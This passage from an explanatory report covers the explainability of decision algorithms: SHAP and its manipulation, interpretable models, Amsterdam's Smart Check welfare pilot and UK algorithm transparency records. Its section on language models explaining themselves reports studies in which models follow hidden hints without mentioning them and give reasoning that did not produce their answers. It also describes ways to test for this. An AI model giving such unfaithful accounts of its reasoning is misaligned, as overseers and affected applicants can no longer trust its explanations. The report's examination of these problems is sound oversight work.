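The sum runs over every set *S* of inputs other than *i*, and *n* is the total number of inputs. *v(S)* is the score when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. For the moves, this gives ⅓ × 14 + ⅙ × 26 + ⅙ × 14 + ⅓ × 26 = 20, as in the table.

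Lundberg and Lee showed that, among explanations that add up contributions, only this method meets three conditions. The contributions must add up to the prediction, an absent input must have a contribution of zero, and an input's contribution must not fall when the model changes so that the input matters more. The calculation grows quickly with the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, each contribution requires calculations over 524,288 different sets of the other inputs, so the software usually works with a sample of them. The baseline is usually an average over a sample of past cases rather than one person.

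### The same score with different reasons

Suppose the company compares the applicant with people who have also moved three times but otherwise resemble the first baseline. The new baseline scores 31, so there are 24 points to divide. SHAP now credits 18 points to the jobs, 6 to the missing document and none to the moves, although the applicant, the tool and the score of 55 are the same. Someone who moved three times to escape a violent partner would have good reason to contest the first explanation, but would not learn from the second that the moves counted.

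Both explanations are correct because they answer different questions. The Act doesn't specify which baseline a company should use, and an applicant who sees only the contributions can't tell which one the company chose.

Results can also change when the company keeps its method but draws a new sample. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained each prediction five times, each time with a new baseline sample of 100 past cases. On a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, with one type of neural network, the most important input differed in 42.9 percent of comparisons between two runs. A better sampling method reduced this to 32.0 percent. The explanations could differ even when the model's confidence in its prediction was very high.

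The problem was much smaller on two datasets with fewer than a thousand people each, where the top-ranked input stayed first in about 96 to 97 percent of runs. A company therefore has to test its own tool. Hwang and colleagues recommend running the explanation several times and reporting how much it varies. This seems practical for individual applicants. Explaining 9,000 cases once took them about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds a case. Five runs for one applicant would therefore take less than a minute.

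Different methods disagree too. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 had seen methods contradict each other about the same prediction. One interviewee recalled a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The researchers then compared six methods available at the time on a neural network trained on COMPAS data. In 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods tended to rank the inputs in opposite orders for some defendants.

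Krishna and colleagues found that LIME and SHAP agreed closely on images. But *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) compared the six inputs that each method picked to explain a transaction and found that only 41 percent were the same.

According to *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022), methods disagree because they have different goals. In the invented tool, one more job and one more missing document each add six points near the applicant's own values, so a line fitted there, as in LIME, would treat the two as equally important. SHAP gives the jobs twice as much credit because it measures the whole distance from the baseline. Data scientists seem to have had no good way to choose between methods. When Krishna and colleagues showed them conflicting explanations, in 86 percent of responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know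 how to decide.

### Explanations that flatter the system

An organisation that faces a complaint has an incentive to pick the most convenient of these explanations, and it can also design the system to produce a convenient one. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that labelled defendants in the COMPAS data as high-risk purely because they were Black. LIME and SHAP rely on altered copies that often look unlike real people, so a second program can learn to recognise them. When this program detected a copy, the system switched to a harmless rule based on an irrelevant input.

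In this experiment, LIME ranked the irrelevant input as the most important for every defendant in the test data, and SHAP did so for 84 percent. The version of the system built to fool LIME still made the racist prediction for all the real defendants, and the version built to fool SHAP did so for 91 percent.

A company can also manipulate the data used to compute the explanation without changing the model. In *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) reduced the apparent contribution of a sensitive input by up to 90 percent, without detection, by manipulating the choice of baseline sample.

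A more recent attack needs only ordinary data preparation. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) kept a model that predicts income fixed and gave SHAP people's ages in 12 bands instead of in years. For one person, age dropped from the most important input to the fifth most important. In health insurance data, putting Black and white people into a single category reduced the importance of race almost to zero. In about 98 percent of cases the contributions still added up to the model's original prediction, so checking the total would not have exposed the change. Analysts routinely group data like this, so bad intent is hard to prove.

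The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a proof that such deception remains possible even when the predictions are public, if the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations without inspecting the model. A regulator can do better by examining the decisions themselves. Slack and colleagues' classifier fooled LIME completely, but counting how many Black and white defendants it labelled high-risk would have exposed its bias. To check an explanation, the regulator needs the model, the baseline data and the settings.

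### How much the ranking depends on judgement

These results cast doubt on two of the ratings behind SHAP's first place. Sovrano and colleagues gave it 4 out of 5 for both stability and resistance to manipulation. They based the stability rating on its results being "usually stable for a fixed model and input", but they were not stable for the neural network on the large credit dataset. If both ratings were 2, SHAP's score for explaining a decision would fall from 0.80 to 0.67, and Anchors would lead with 0.68. For technical documentation, lowering only SHAP's stability rating by one point would put RuleSHAP first.

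Sovrano and colleagues tested how sensitive the ranking was only by changing the weights of the legal requirements by up to 0.2, which left the order of the methods the same. They did not vary the ratings of the methods, which are at least as open to dispute. They caution that their top faithfulness rating is for exact SHAP values, and that the approximations used in practice can be less faithful. They present the scores as a guide to promising methods, not as proof of compliance, and want legal and technical experts to test them on real systems.

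Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, compare methods against the same laws but favour systems that set out arguments for and against a conclusion, because legal decisions involve rules with exceptions and conflicting values. They also read the Act's oversight requirements as favouring systems that are transparent by design over post-hoc explanation. Sovrano and colleagues' table of required properties is probably more useful than their ranking, since a company can use the table to test any method.

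### The case for a model that needs no second explanation

Sovrano and colleagues left out interpretable models because they were comparing ways of explaining opaque ones. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin considers this the wrong starting point. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the opaque model perfectly, nobody would need the model. An explanation that matches 90 percent of the model's predictions is wrong for one person in ten, and that person can't know it.

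Rudin also illustrates Busuioc's point that an imitation may rely on different variables from the original. Her example is ProPublica's investigation, which accused COMPAS of racial bias. ProPublica imitated the secret tool with a simple model that used race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so COMPAS could have produced similar results without using race. Rudin thinks it would be more honest to call such imitations "summaries of predictions".

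Opaque models also make it harder for officials to combine a score with what they know. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, according to Rudin, and many judges may not realise this. A judge with a readable model would see that the factor was missing and could allow for it. Complicated models make clerical mistakes more likely. COMPAS needs so much information that if staff mistype 1 percent of the entries, more than half of all forms will contain an error.

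Like Busuioc, Rudin answers the objection about accuracy by pointing to a simple model that did as well as COMPAS. She finds that with well-organised data, such as criminal records or loan histories, simple and complex models often don't differ significantly in accuracy. When she helped predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on the same data. The larger gains came from reading the results, noticing problems in the data and fixing them.

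The strongest evidence against her comes from newer models. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 methods on 14 datasets of borrowers who did or did not repay. Models already trained on huge numbers of other tables, often artificial ones, did best on average. Their advantage was greatest where there were few past cases or few defaults, which could easily be true for a small lender or a new benefit scheme. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) describes this kind of model as opaque, but it also found some orderly structure inside one, so researchers may eventually learn to interpret them.

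Post-hoc methods can also reveal faults that accuracy figures do not show. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that distinguished online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 percent accuracy. The explanations showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. An imperfect explanation was enough to expose this mistake, but an explanation that revealed no faults would not have proved that the classifier was sound. An applicant contesting a decision also needs more reliable reasons than a developer looking for bugs.

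An interpretable model does not guarantee good oversight. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at detecting and correcting errors.

Rudin claims that accuracy and readability need not conflict, and a benchmark on which opaque models do better on average doesn't refute this. Baesens and colleagues themselves cite studies in which new interpretable models lost little accuracy. The difference in accuracy has to be measured for each task. Suppose the city's readable model would wrongly flag 600 people a year and the opaque one 590. Choosing the opaque model would spare ten people a false accusation, but everyone flagged would get a less reliable explanation. If the opaque model would wrongly flag only 300, many people would accept worse explanations. The Act doesn't expressly require a company to build the readable model and publish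 the comparison, so the public may never learn how large the difference is.

### When a language model explains itself

A city might instead use a large language model that reads the whole application and writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it recommends a decision. This text is much easier to read than a list of SHAP values, and an official could copy it into a letter. But it explains the decision only if it reflects what produced the recommendation.

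*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats reasoning as faithful when the information in the prompt affects the answer through the written steps. If the information bypasses those steps, they may look plausible without having affected the answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) identifies two common failures, giving reasons that played no part in the answer and leaving out reasons that did. Sovrano and colleagues read Article 86 as requiring explanations of decisions to avoid both.

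Both failures occur. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments from 2023 and 2025 in which researchers put a hint about the answer into the prompt. The models frequently followed the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. The paper also covers 2026 work in which models kept writing out reasoning long after they had settled on an answer. According to the overview in *Lie to Me* (2026), stated reasoning is also frequently unfaithful in natural settings, without planted hints, and its faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning.

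*Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites more encouraging evidence from two 2025 studies, in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to get the answer right. This may help with complicated cases, but it is less reassuring for routine applications, where a model could probably reach its recommendation without writing out its reasoning.

It is unclear whether larger models are more faithful in their reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) says early tests found that they generally were, but *Legibility is Not Interpretability* reports evidence of unfaithfulness, especially in larger models. A city therefore can't assume that buying a larger model will solve the problem of unfaithful reasoning.

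The city can test the model it has. *Position* (2026) describes a method that changes the facts presented as decisive in the model's reasoning and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. Suppose the model recommends refusing an application and gives undeclared income as the reason. The city removes the undeclared income from a copy of the file and runs the model again. If the model still recommends refusal, the stated reason was at best incomplete. The city should also change details that the reasoning did not mention, such as the applicant's name or nationality. If changing one of them reverses the recommendation, the letter would have left out a detail that affected the result.

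Such tests work for a single applicant, as Article 86 requires, and don't depend on the model's own account, but they can miss an influence nobody thought to vary. The city could reduce that risk by having the official decide from the evidence and explain the decision in their own words, and by disclosing the model's recommendation. But this explanation would also be incomplete if the recommendation had influenced the official without their noticing.

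## Amsterdam's explainable welfare algorithm

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, an algorithm to pick out welfare applications for investigation. The city chose an interpretable model of the kind Rudin recommends, tested it for bias, described it in a public register and tried it on real applicants. The trial went badly, and the city dropped the algorithm.

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read every welfare application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank statements, summon the applicant to city hall or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint report by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Smart Check was supposed to take over the caseworkers' first screening, flag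 fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those it flagged. The city projected that this would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

### How to read one score

Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. A score above 0.56 sent the application for further investigation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The designers left out gender, nationality and age. They also tried to avoid inputs such as postcodes, which can indirectly reveal an applicant's ethnic background.

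The model was an explainable boosting machine (EBM), a type that Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, describe with the formula

*g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)*.

Here *E[y]* is the predicted probability that an application deserves investigation, and *β₀* is a starting value. Each *fⱼ* is a curve showing one input's contribution, and each optional *fᵢⱼ* gives the joint contribution of two inputs. The function *g* converts the probability to a scale on which contributions can be added. For a yes-or-no question, *g* is usually the logarithm of the odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). During training, the software cycles through the inputs repeatedly, adjusting one curve at a time in very small steps, so the order of the inputs doesn't matter.

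To score an application, the software looks up each contribution and adds them. The contributions below are invented.

| Part of the score | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −0.10 |
| Earlier benefits | +0.25 |
| Assets | +0.40 |
| Four addresses on file | +0.20 |
| The other twelve inputs together | −0.40 |
| **Total** | **0.35** |

A total of 0.35 corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−0.35), or 0.59, which is above the threshold. If the addresses had contributed nothing, the total would have been 0.15 and the probability 0.54, and the applicant would not have been investigated. The model itself uses these contributions to calculate the probability, so explaining the result doesn't require choosing a baseline, as SHAP does.

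The city probably gave up little accuracy by using an EBM. Nori and colleagues, who developed the EBM software at Microsoft, compared it with other models on five datasets. They measured how often each model ranked a random positive case above a random negative one. On income data for 32,561 people, the EBM scored 0.928, the same as the best opaque model. On credit card fraud, it scored 0.975, slightly below the best score of 0.981.

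But someone who studied all the curves couldn't have seen whether Smart Check treated migrants worse, because there was no curve for nationality. If migrants tend to have more addresses on file, for example, the address curve will raise their scores more often. Finding out whether migrants were treated worse requires the results for each group.

The curves also depend on the model's training data, which came from 3,400 past investigations. The city admitted that its labels for these cases were open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had wrongly suspected one group more often, an EBM could reproduce their mistake, even though its curves would still be readable.

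### Which group the model treated worse

Lighthouse Reports obtained results for applicants with and without Dutch citizenship under the city's first model. Converted from the published percentages into numbers per 1,000 applicants in each group, they look like this:

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and deserved investigation | 354 | 209 |
| Flagged, but did not deserve it | 177 | 137 |
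| Not flagged, but deserved investigation | 243 | 261 |
| Not flagged, and did not deserve it | 226 | 393 |

There are several ways to turn these counts into a measure of fairness.

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate: share flagged among those who did not deserve it | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |
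| False discovery rate: share of flags that were wrong | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |
| False positive share: wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |

Non-Dutch applicants with sound applications had a 44 percent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 percent for Dutch applicants with sound applications. But a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, so each group could point to a measure on which it fared worse. The two measures gave opposite results because, according to the city's labels, 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants in these data deserved investigation, compared with 47 percent of the Dutch ones.

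The conflict follows from a simple identity. Wrongly flagged people are a share of everyone flagged and also a share of everyone who did not deserve investigation, so

share flagged × false discovery rate = false positive rate × share not deserving investigation.

For non-Dutch applicants, 0.530 × 0.333 and 0.439 × 0.403 both give 0.177. For Dutch applicants, 0.346 × 0.396 and 0.259 × 0.530 both give 0.137. If two groups have the same values for the first three quantities, they must also have the same value for the fourth. So if one group really contains more people who deserve investigation, a model that wrongly flags anyone can't treat the groups equally on all three measures.

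Lighthouse Reports goes further and claims that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another, but the identity doesn't imply that. Two of the three measures can be equal, and improving a bad model may narrow several gaps at once. The conclusion also depends on the groups really being different. The 60 and 47 percent come from city staff's judgements, and if staff were harsher on non-Dutch applicants, part of the difference comes from that harshness rather than from the applicants.

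Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This aim is reasonable but may not satisfy an honest applicant. Suppose the city had brought both groups to 13.7 percent. Non-Dutch applicants with sound applications would still have had a 34 percent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 percent for Dutch ones, because the same number of wrong flags would be spread over fewer people.

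### What welfare recipients said

The city had asked for outside opinions on the project long before it had these results. Its data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups, did not approve it.

City staff presented Smart Check to the council in late 2021, and in March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council objected that treating a person's year of birth as a risk factor was discriminatory, that processing so much personal data to find a few irregularities was disproportionate, and that the city was using algorithms on its citizens without transparency or democratic control. In its letter, the council said that only about 3 percent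 of applications were fraudulent.

The developers removed age and reduced the number of inputs, but the project continued. The council could influence the design but not decide whether the project went ahead, which is the weakness that Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want to fix. Members of the elected city council also had no power over that decision at first. They learned of Smart Check in March 2023, the month the city planned to start the pilot, and one of them, Elisabeth IJmker, told the Pulitzer Center journalists that they were "being informed" and not asked to vote. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, a department would have needed the city council's permission first if Smart Check counted as surveillance technology.

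### Reweighting the data

In May 2022 the city tested its first model on applications from the previous year. Staff reinvestigated the flagged ones, without consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Unusually, the city also checked its caseworkers for bias, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

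The city then tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data. In a hypothetical set of 200 past cases, 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western applicants deserved investigation. The developers could count each of the 60 as 0.83 of a case and each of the 40 as 1.25 cases, so that both groups would contribute 50. They would then count the remaining non-Western cases for more and the remaining Western cases for less. A model trained on the weighted data would be less likely to treat inputs typical of non-Western applicants as signs of a problem.

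This worked on the old applications. Western and non-Western applicants were now about equally likely to be wrongly flagged, and the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. But the gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The model also became less fair to full-time parents, a group the city had not checked.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned about side effects like this. He argued that reweighting by nationality might help migrants on average but still leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain districts, worse off. An agency can't test every combination, because the groups soon become too small to measure.

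### The pilot on real applicants

In 2023 the city piloted Smart Check on nearly 1,600 new applications. The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, April to July according to the city's register entry, and April to August according to openresearch.amsterdam. The sources also disagree on whether a caseworker screened the same applications in parallel. Without parallel screening, the city could not have compared Smart Check and its caseworkers on the same people.

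According to Lighthouse Reports, the model led to more investigations instead of fewer, and its flags were hardly more likely than the caseworkers' to uncover a problem. The bias had also reversed, with Smart Check now wrongly flagging women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

The city's research platform gives a more favourable account, in which the model seemed to perform better than the old method, false positives fell, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account of the model's performance is more convincing because they published the data behind it, but "inconclusive" may fairly describe some of the bias results. In a hypothetical pilot of 800 men and 800 women, if the model wrongly flagged 80 men, a rate 22 percent higher for women would mean 98 women wrongly flagged. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, chance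 would produce a gap that large about 15 percent of the time.

The increase in investigations is easier to explain. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7 percent of people. The first model's results for Dutch applicants illustrate the effect of this difference. The model caught 44 percent of the applications that deserved investigation and wrongly flagged 26 percent of the others. If 470 of 1,000 applicants deserve investigation, these rates give 209 correct flags and 137 wrong ones. If only 70 deserve it, they give 31 correct flags and about 240 wrong ones. The pilot can't have gone that badly, because Smart Check's flags were about as reliable as the caseworkers'. But the example shows how a model can do well on old investigations and still flag far too many people in ordinary use, without any change in its curves.

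Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this problem by raising the threshold. The bias was harder to fix. The pilot's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about 12 more months of testing, though he conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the project, and the city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

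### The entry in the register

Dutch public bodies describe their algorithms in a national Algorithm Register, which had 1,486 entries in mid-2026. The entries range from welfare checks to a tool that predicts when underground waste containers need emptying. Amsterdam submitted Smart Check in the spring of 2023, after the reweighted model had done well in tests but before the pilot had produced results.

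*Researchworthiness*, the English version of the Algorithm Register entry, describes the human oversight. An enforcement employee first checks whether a flagged application is worth investigating. If it is, a second employee investigates, and a third, from another department, decides on the benefit. The city also wrote work instructions to counter automation bias and trained its staff to use the model's output. The English version is an automatic translation that may contain errors, so the Dutch text is the authority on exact wording.

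Of the three people involved in a case, only the first can spare an applicant a needless investigation. The second carries out the investigation, and the third can only prevent a wrong decision afterwards. So the safeguard against needless investigations, the harm Amsterdam most wanted to reduce, was one employee who had just seen the model's flag. The city doesn't report how often that employee rejected a flag, though this would be the most useful figure in the entry.

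The entry also lacks the pilot's results. The city last changed it on 10 September 2025, almost two years after the alderman's announcement, and lists Smart Check as "out of use". Yet in the English text the city still claims that the model judges which applications deserve investigation better than a staff member can, and that it treats groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city also still describes the pilot as a future test of whether the new method is better for residents. The claims about the model roughly match the tests before the pilot, so the city probably believed them when it wrote them. A reader now would conclude that Amsterdam had given up a better and fairer method for no apparent reason.

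The entry lists broad types of data, such as income, assets and housing, but omits the curves and the threshold. Readers can learn from it that the model is explainable, but it doesn't give them enough information to explain any individual score.

Smart Check is in the register, but public bodies have no legal duty to register most algorithms that affect citizens, according to *Kaderwet toetsing algoritmen* (Six Dijkstra and Kathmann), the explanatory memorandum to a bill by two members of the Dutch parliament. A 2025 inventory by government departments found 357 algorithms, of which 247 were "impactful" but only 13 counted as high-risk AI systems under the EU AI Act. *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026), from the news site Gemeente.nu, reports that entries are incomplete and that algorithms municipalities buy from vendors are a blind spot.

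The national benefits agency is still using an unregistered algorithm with serious flaws, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026). The algorithm identifies parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that the agency can offer them help. The Netherlands Court of Audit worried in 2025 that the agency could use parents' confidential disclosures to detect fraud.

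Six Dijkstra and Kathmann point out that registration does not show that an organisation uses an algorithm responsibly. Their bill would require public bodies to test risk-profiling algorithms for discrimination, publish the results in the register and mention them in letters to citizens. Under such a rule, Amsterdam would have had to publish test results for each group along with its claim of equal treatment.

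The bill would also treat machine learning as unsuitable for enforcement, in favour of simple rules. That would exclude Smart Check even though its arithmetic is easy to follow. The memorandum's main example suggests that simple rules alone do not prevent discrimination. Between 2010 and 2023 the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used three criteria chosen by people to select students for checks on their housing grants: level of education, age and distance from their parents' home. Students at the lowest vocational levels received higher risk scores. In 2014, 63 percent of them had a non-European migration background, compared with 13 percent of university students. The government later apologised for indirect discrimination and announced more than €61 million in compensation. Anyone could have read DUO's rules, but it took population statistics to establish whom they affected, so the case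 supports the bill's tests much more strongly than its ban on machine learning.

Amnesty International has called on governments to stop using risk-profiling algorithms altogether (van Trigt, 2026, in *Amnesty International*). A better register entry would not address the concerns of those who agree.

### Testing the model from outside

Lighthouse Reports requested Smart Check's code and documents in early 2023. In other investigations it had fought for more than a year to obtain such material, but Amsterdam handed it over at once. The journalists could then see how the model would score a hypothetical applicant. They still needed to know how the model had affected real people, but data protection law barred the city from sharing individual records.

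Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes the solution, a form of remote access. The journalists wrote tests and sent the code to city officials, who ran it on the real data and returned only totals. The city supplied counts of correct and incorrect results, before and after reweighting, for applicants divided in eight ways, such as by gender or citizenship. The counts covered the training data, the old applications and the pilot. With them, the journalists could calculate all the fairness measures without seeing anyone's file.

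The arrangement depends on trusting the city, which could have returned invented numbers. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of this, and the totals largely matched internal reports. But the city could not reproduce its original division of the data into training and test cases, and some results for the reweighted model differed from its published bias report by more than rounding could explain. A regulator with access to the records could run the same code and remove most of the doubt.

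Disclosure arguably worked. Amsterdam opened its model to critics, who verified the city's findings and discovered a bias against parents that the city had missed. The prospect of scrutiny may also have influenced the decision to stop. Groot Wassink later told the council that other parties would rightly have criticised him if the pilot had shown an "enormous bias".

The city's own measurements during the pilot exposed the model's poor performance, and the alderman stopped the project in 2023, before the journalists published their audit in 2025. The readable curves and the register entry could not have revealed that the model would flag too many people or that its bias would reverse, because both failures appeared only when the city compared flags on new applications with what investigators found. Outside access was valuable for checking and extending those results, but it came from a records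 request and months of cooperation, neither of which the register provides.

The pilot therefore supports Green's demand for testing more than it supports explainability or registration. It also shows a limit of testing before launch, because Smart Check had passed its tests on old applications. If the city had adopted it based on those tests, the explanations for individual scores would have been just as clear, and residents would have had little reason to doubt the register.

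Amsterdam has since returned to screening by caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, told the Pulitzer Center journalists that stopping the project was a decision in favour of a biased process. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

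## Government disclosure schemes in the United Kingdom and Australia

British public bodies publish one record for each algorithmic tool under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), just as Amsterdam's register entry covered a single algorithm. Australia's federal government instead asks each agency for one statement about its use of AI as a whole, which doesn't have to name any particular system. Both governments hope these documents will increase public trust, and neither has passed a statute requiring them.

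### What goes into a British record

The template has two tiers. Tier 1 is a short summary for the general public, and Tier 2 gives more detail for readers such as journalists, campaigners and researchers. The UK government's guidance on completing the template, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), recommends about 150 words on how the tool fits into decisions and how people oversee it. Most teams need three to five hours to write a record once they have the information.

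| Part of the record | What the public body describes | How much choice it has |
|---|---|---|
| Human decisions and review | What staff decide, and how they can review or overrule the tool | It need not say how often they overrule it |
| Appeals | How people can challenge a decision | It can explain why no appeal is needed, unless the tool makes significant decisions without a person |
| Model performance | How well the model works, and any tests for bias | It chooses the measures |
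| Risks | What could go wrong and what it does about it | It decides which risks to list |
| Impact assessments | A summary of each assessment, or a link to the full text | It can publish either |

The fields a body must fill in have changed over time. The first version, the UK government's *Algorithmic transparency data standard*, required the field on human decisions but not the field on what information the tool gives the decision-maker. A detailed description of the tool's rules and criteria was optional in *Algorithmic Transparency Standard in a standard format iteration 2* (2022). The page for the current template, the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* (2021), now includes an instruction to complete all sections, although the guidance, which seems to describe an earlier version, still lists the detailed description as optional.

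A body can complete the performance section without reporting the most important figure, precision, which for a fraud tool is the share of flags that were right. The guidance suggests precision, but it also suggests overall accuracy and measures of computing efficiency, so a body can pick a flattering measure, as companies can under the EU's AI Act.

### A model answer without an error rate

The guidance includes a fictional record to show what officials expect. In it, a council uses an algorithm to assign about 3,000 children a year to secondary schools. Admissions staff "sense check" the results, schools review their own allocations, and a director approves the list. The tool shows staff how each factor contributed to a child's place and maps the homes of successful and unsuccessful applicants. Staff can overrule the tool's results.

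The example describes the oversight procedure fairly well, but its performance section is weaker. The supplier tests that the model runs without errors and meets its objectives. The council compares how often children of different sexes and religions get a school they prefer, and adjusts the model if a parity score falls below 0.85. If that score is a ratio and 80 percent of girls get a preferred school, at least 68 percent of boys must too. The council also counts how many allocations its staff overrule and how many appeals succeed, but the example contains neither number.

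With those two numbers, the council could put an upper limit on the share of mistakes its reviewers catch. If staff corrected 30 allocations and 15 families later won appeals, the council would know of 45 mistakes, of which its reviewers had caught 30. The reviewers would have caught at most two-thirds of all mistakes, because some families with a good case never appeal. Appeals would be especially likely to miss errors in children's estimated travel times. A proprietary neural network produces these estimates, and a parent who suspects that one is wrong may have no way to prove it.

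Bodies completing the template also describe the process the tool replaced and the benefits they expect. The fictional council used to rely on spreadsheets that only one employee fully understood, and it expects fewer errors from the new tool. Green would want the council to measure errors under both methods before switching. The template has room for such a comparison but no question about it.

### From six records to more than 120

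The UK government published the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) in November 2021, tried it out with departments and councils, and made it mandatory for central government in February 2024. The government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports 59 records by 8 May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous 12 months. Officials had therefore added only six in the first two and a half years, during most of which the standard was voluntary. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, puts the total at 125 in 2026. *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, by Tesseract, a private firm that collected every record, counts 136 from 73 public bodies.

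The mandate clearly led departments to publish more, but it is hard to tell how much is still missing. The Government Digital Service, which runs the scheme, reports that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for all the in-scope tools they had identified as of March that year. Departments searched for those tools themselves, and the claim doesn't cover their arm's-length bodies, which include the prison and probation service. Nobody outside government has a list of tools that would let them check the records for omissions.

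The total also includes both trivial and consequential tools. One record describes the supercomputer that produces weather forecasts. Another describes a tool that helps decide which garages inspectors visit to check that they properly carry out MOT tests, the regular British roadworthiness tests. Camden Council in London has a record for RentSense, which identifies tenants who are falling behind on rent so that the council can help them. This record is voluntary because the mandate does not yet cover local councils.

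In central government, the mandate covers tools that significantly influence decisions about people or interact directly with the public. It applies from the pilot stage, so the public may not learn of a tool until it is already affecting them.

### Whether disclosure helps people cheat

A common objection to records like these is that people will use them to game the system. People did game the Polish job centre rules, and the guidance warns that someone might change their behaviour to avoid setting off a fraud alert. Suppose the MOT tool gave a higher risk rating to garages that pass nearly every car. A dishonest garage that knew this could fail a few sound cars and keep passing dangerous ones.

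Under the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024), a department decides what to publish by imagining a freedom of information request for the complete record. It publishes what it would release in response and removes the rest or describes it less precisely. It publishes nothing only if it could not confirm that the tool exists. For a tool that is easy to game, it might describe the broad type of data and omit the exact sources. It can also mark a field as exempt and give the reason.

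The same policy warns departments against using commercial secrecy too freely. It says that companies that want to sell tools for decisions about the public should accept this much openness, and that departments should tell them so when inviting bids. Officials also call secrecy a weak defence against hacking, and suspect that a tool made vulnerable by a record like this already has weaknesses that need fixing.

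The gaming objection is convincing for inputs and thresholds, but much less so for the share of flags that turn out to be wrong, because a claimant who learns that most flags are wrong still doesn't know how to avoid one. The share of fraud that a tool misses is a harder case, since a fraudster who reads that it misses 70 percent of fraud would know that the odds are good. A department could publish the first figure and withhold the second, but the public then couldn't judge whether the fraud the tool catches justifies the false alarms.

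The risk of gaming is not always the real obstacle to disclosure. The DWP released its error figures for housing benefit flags under freedom of information law, so by the government's own test they should be suitable for a public record. But the template has no question specifically about them. A department in the same position could leave out its error figures, report the results of a promising pilot, and still complete every section.

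### An evaluation without published results, and demands for a law

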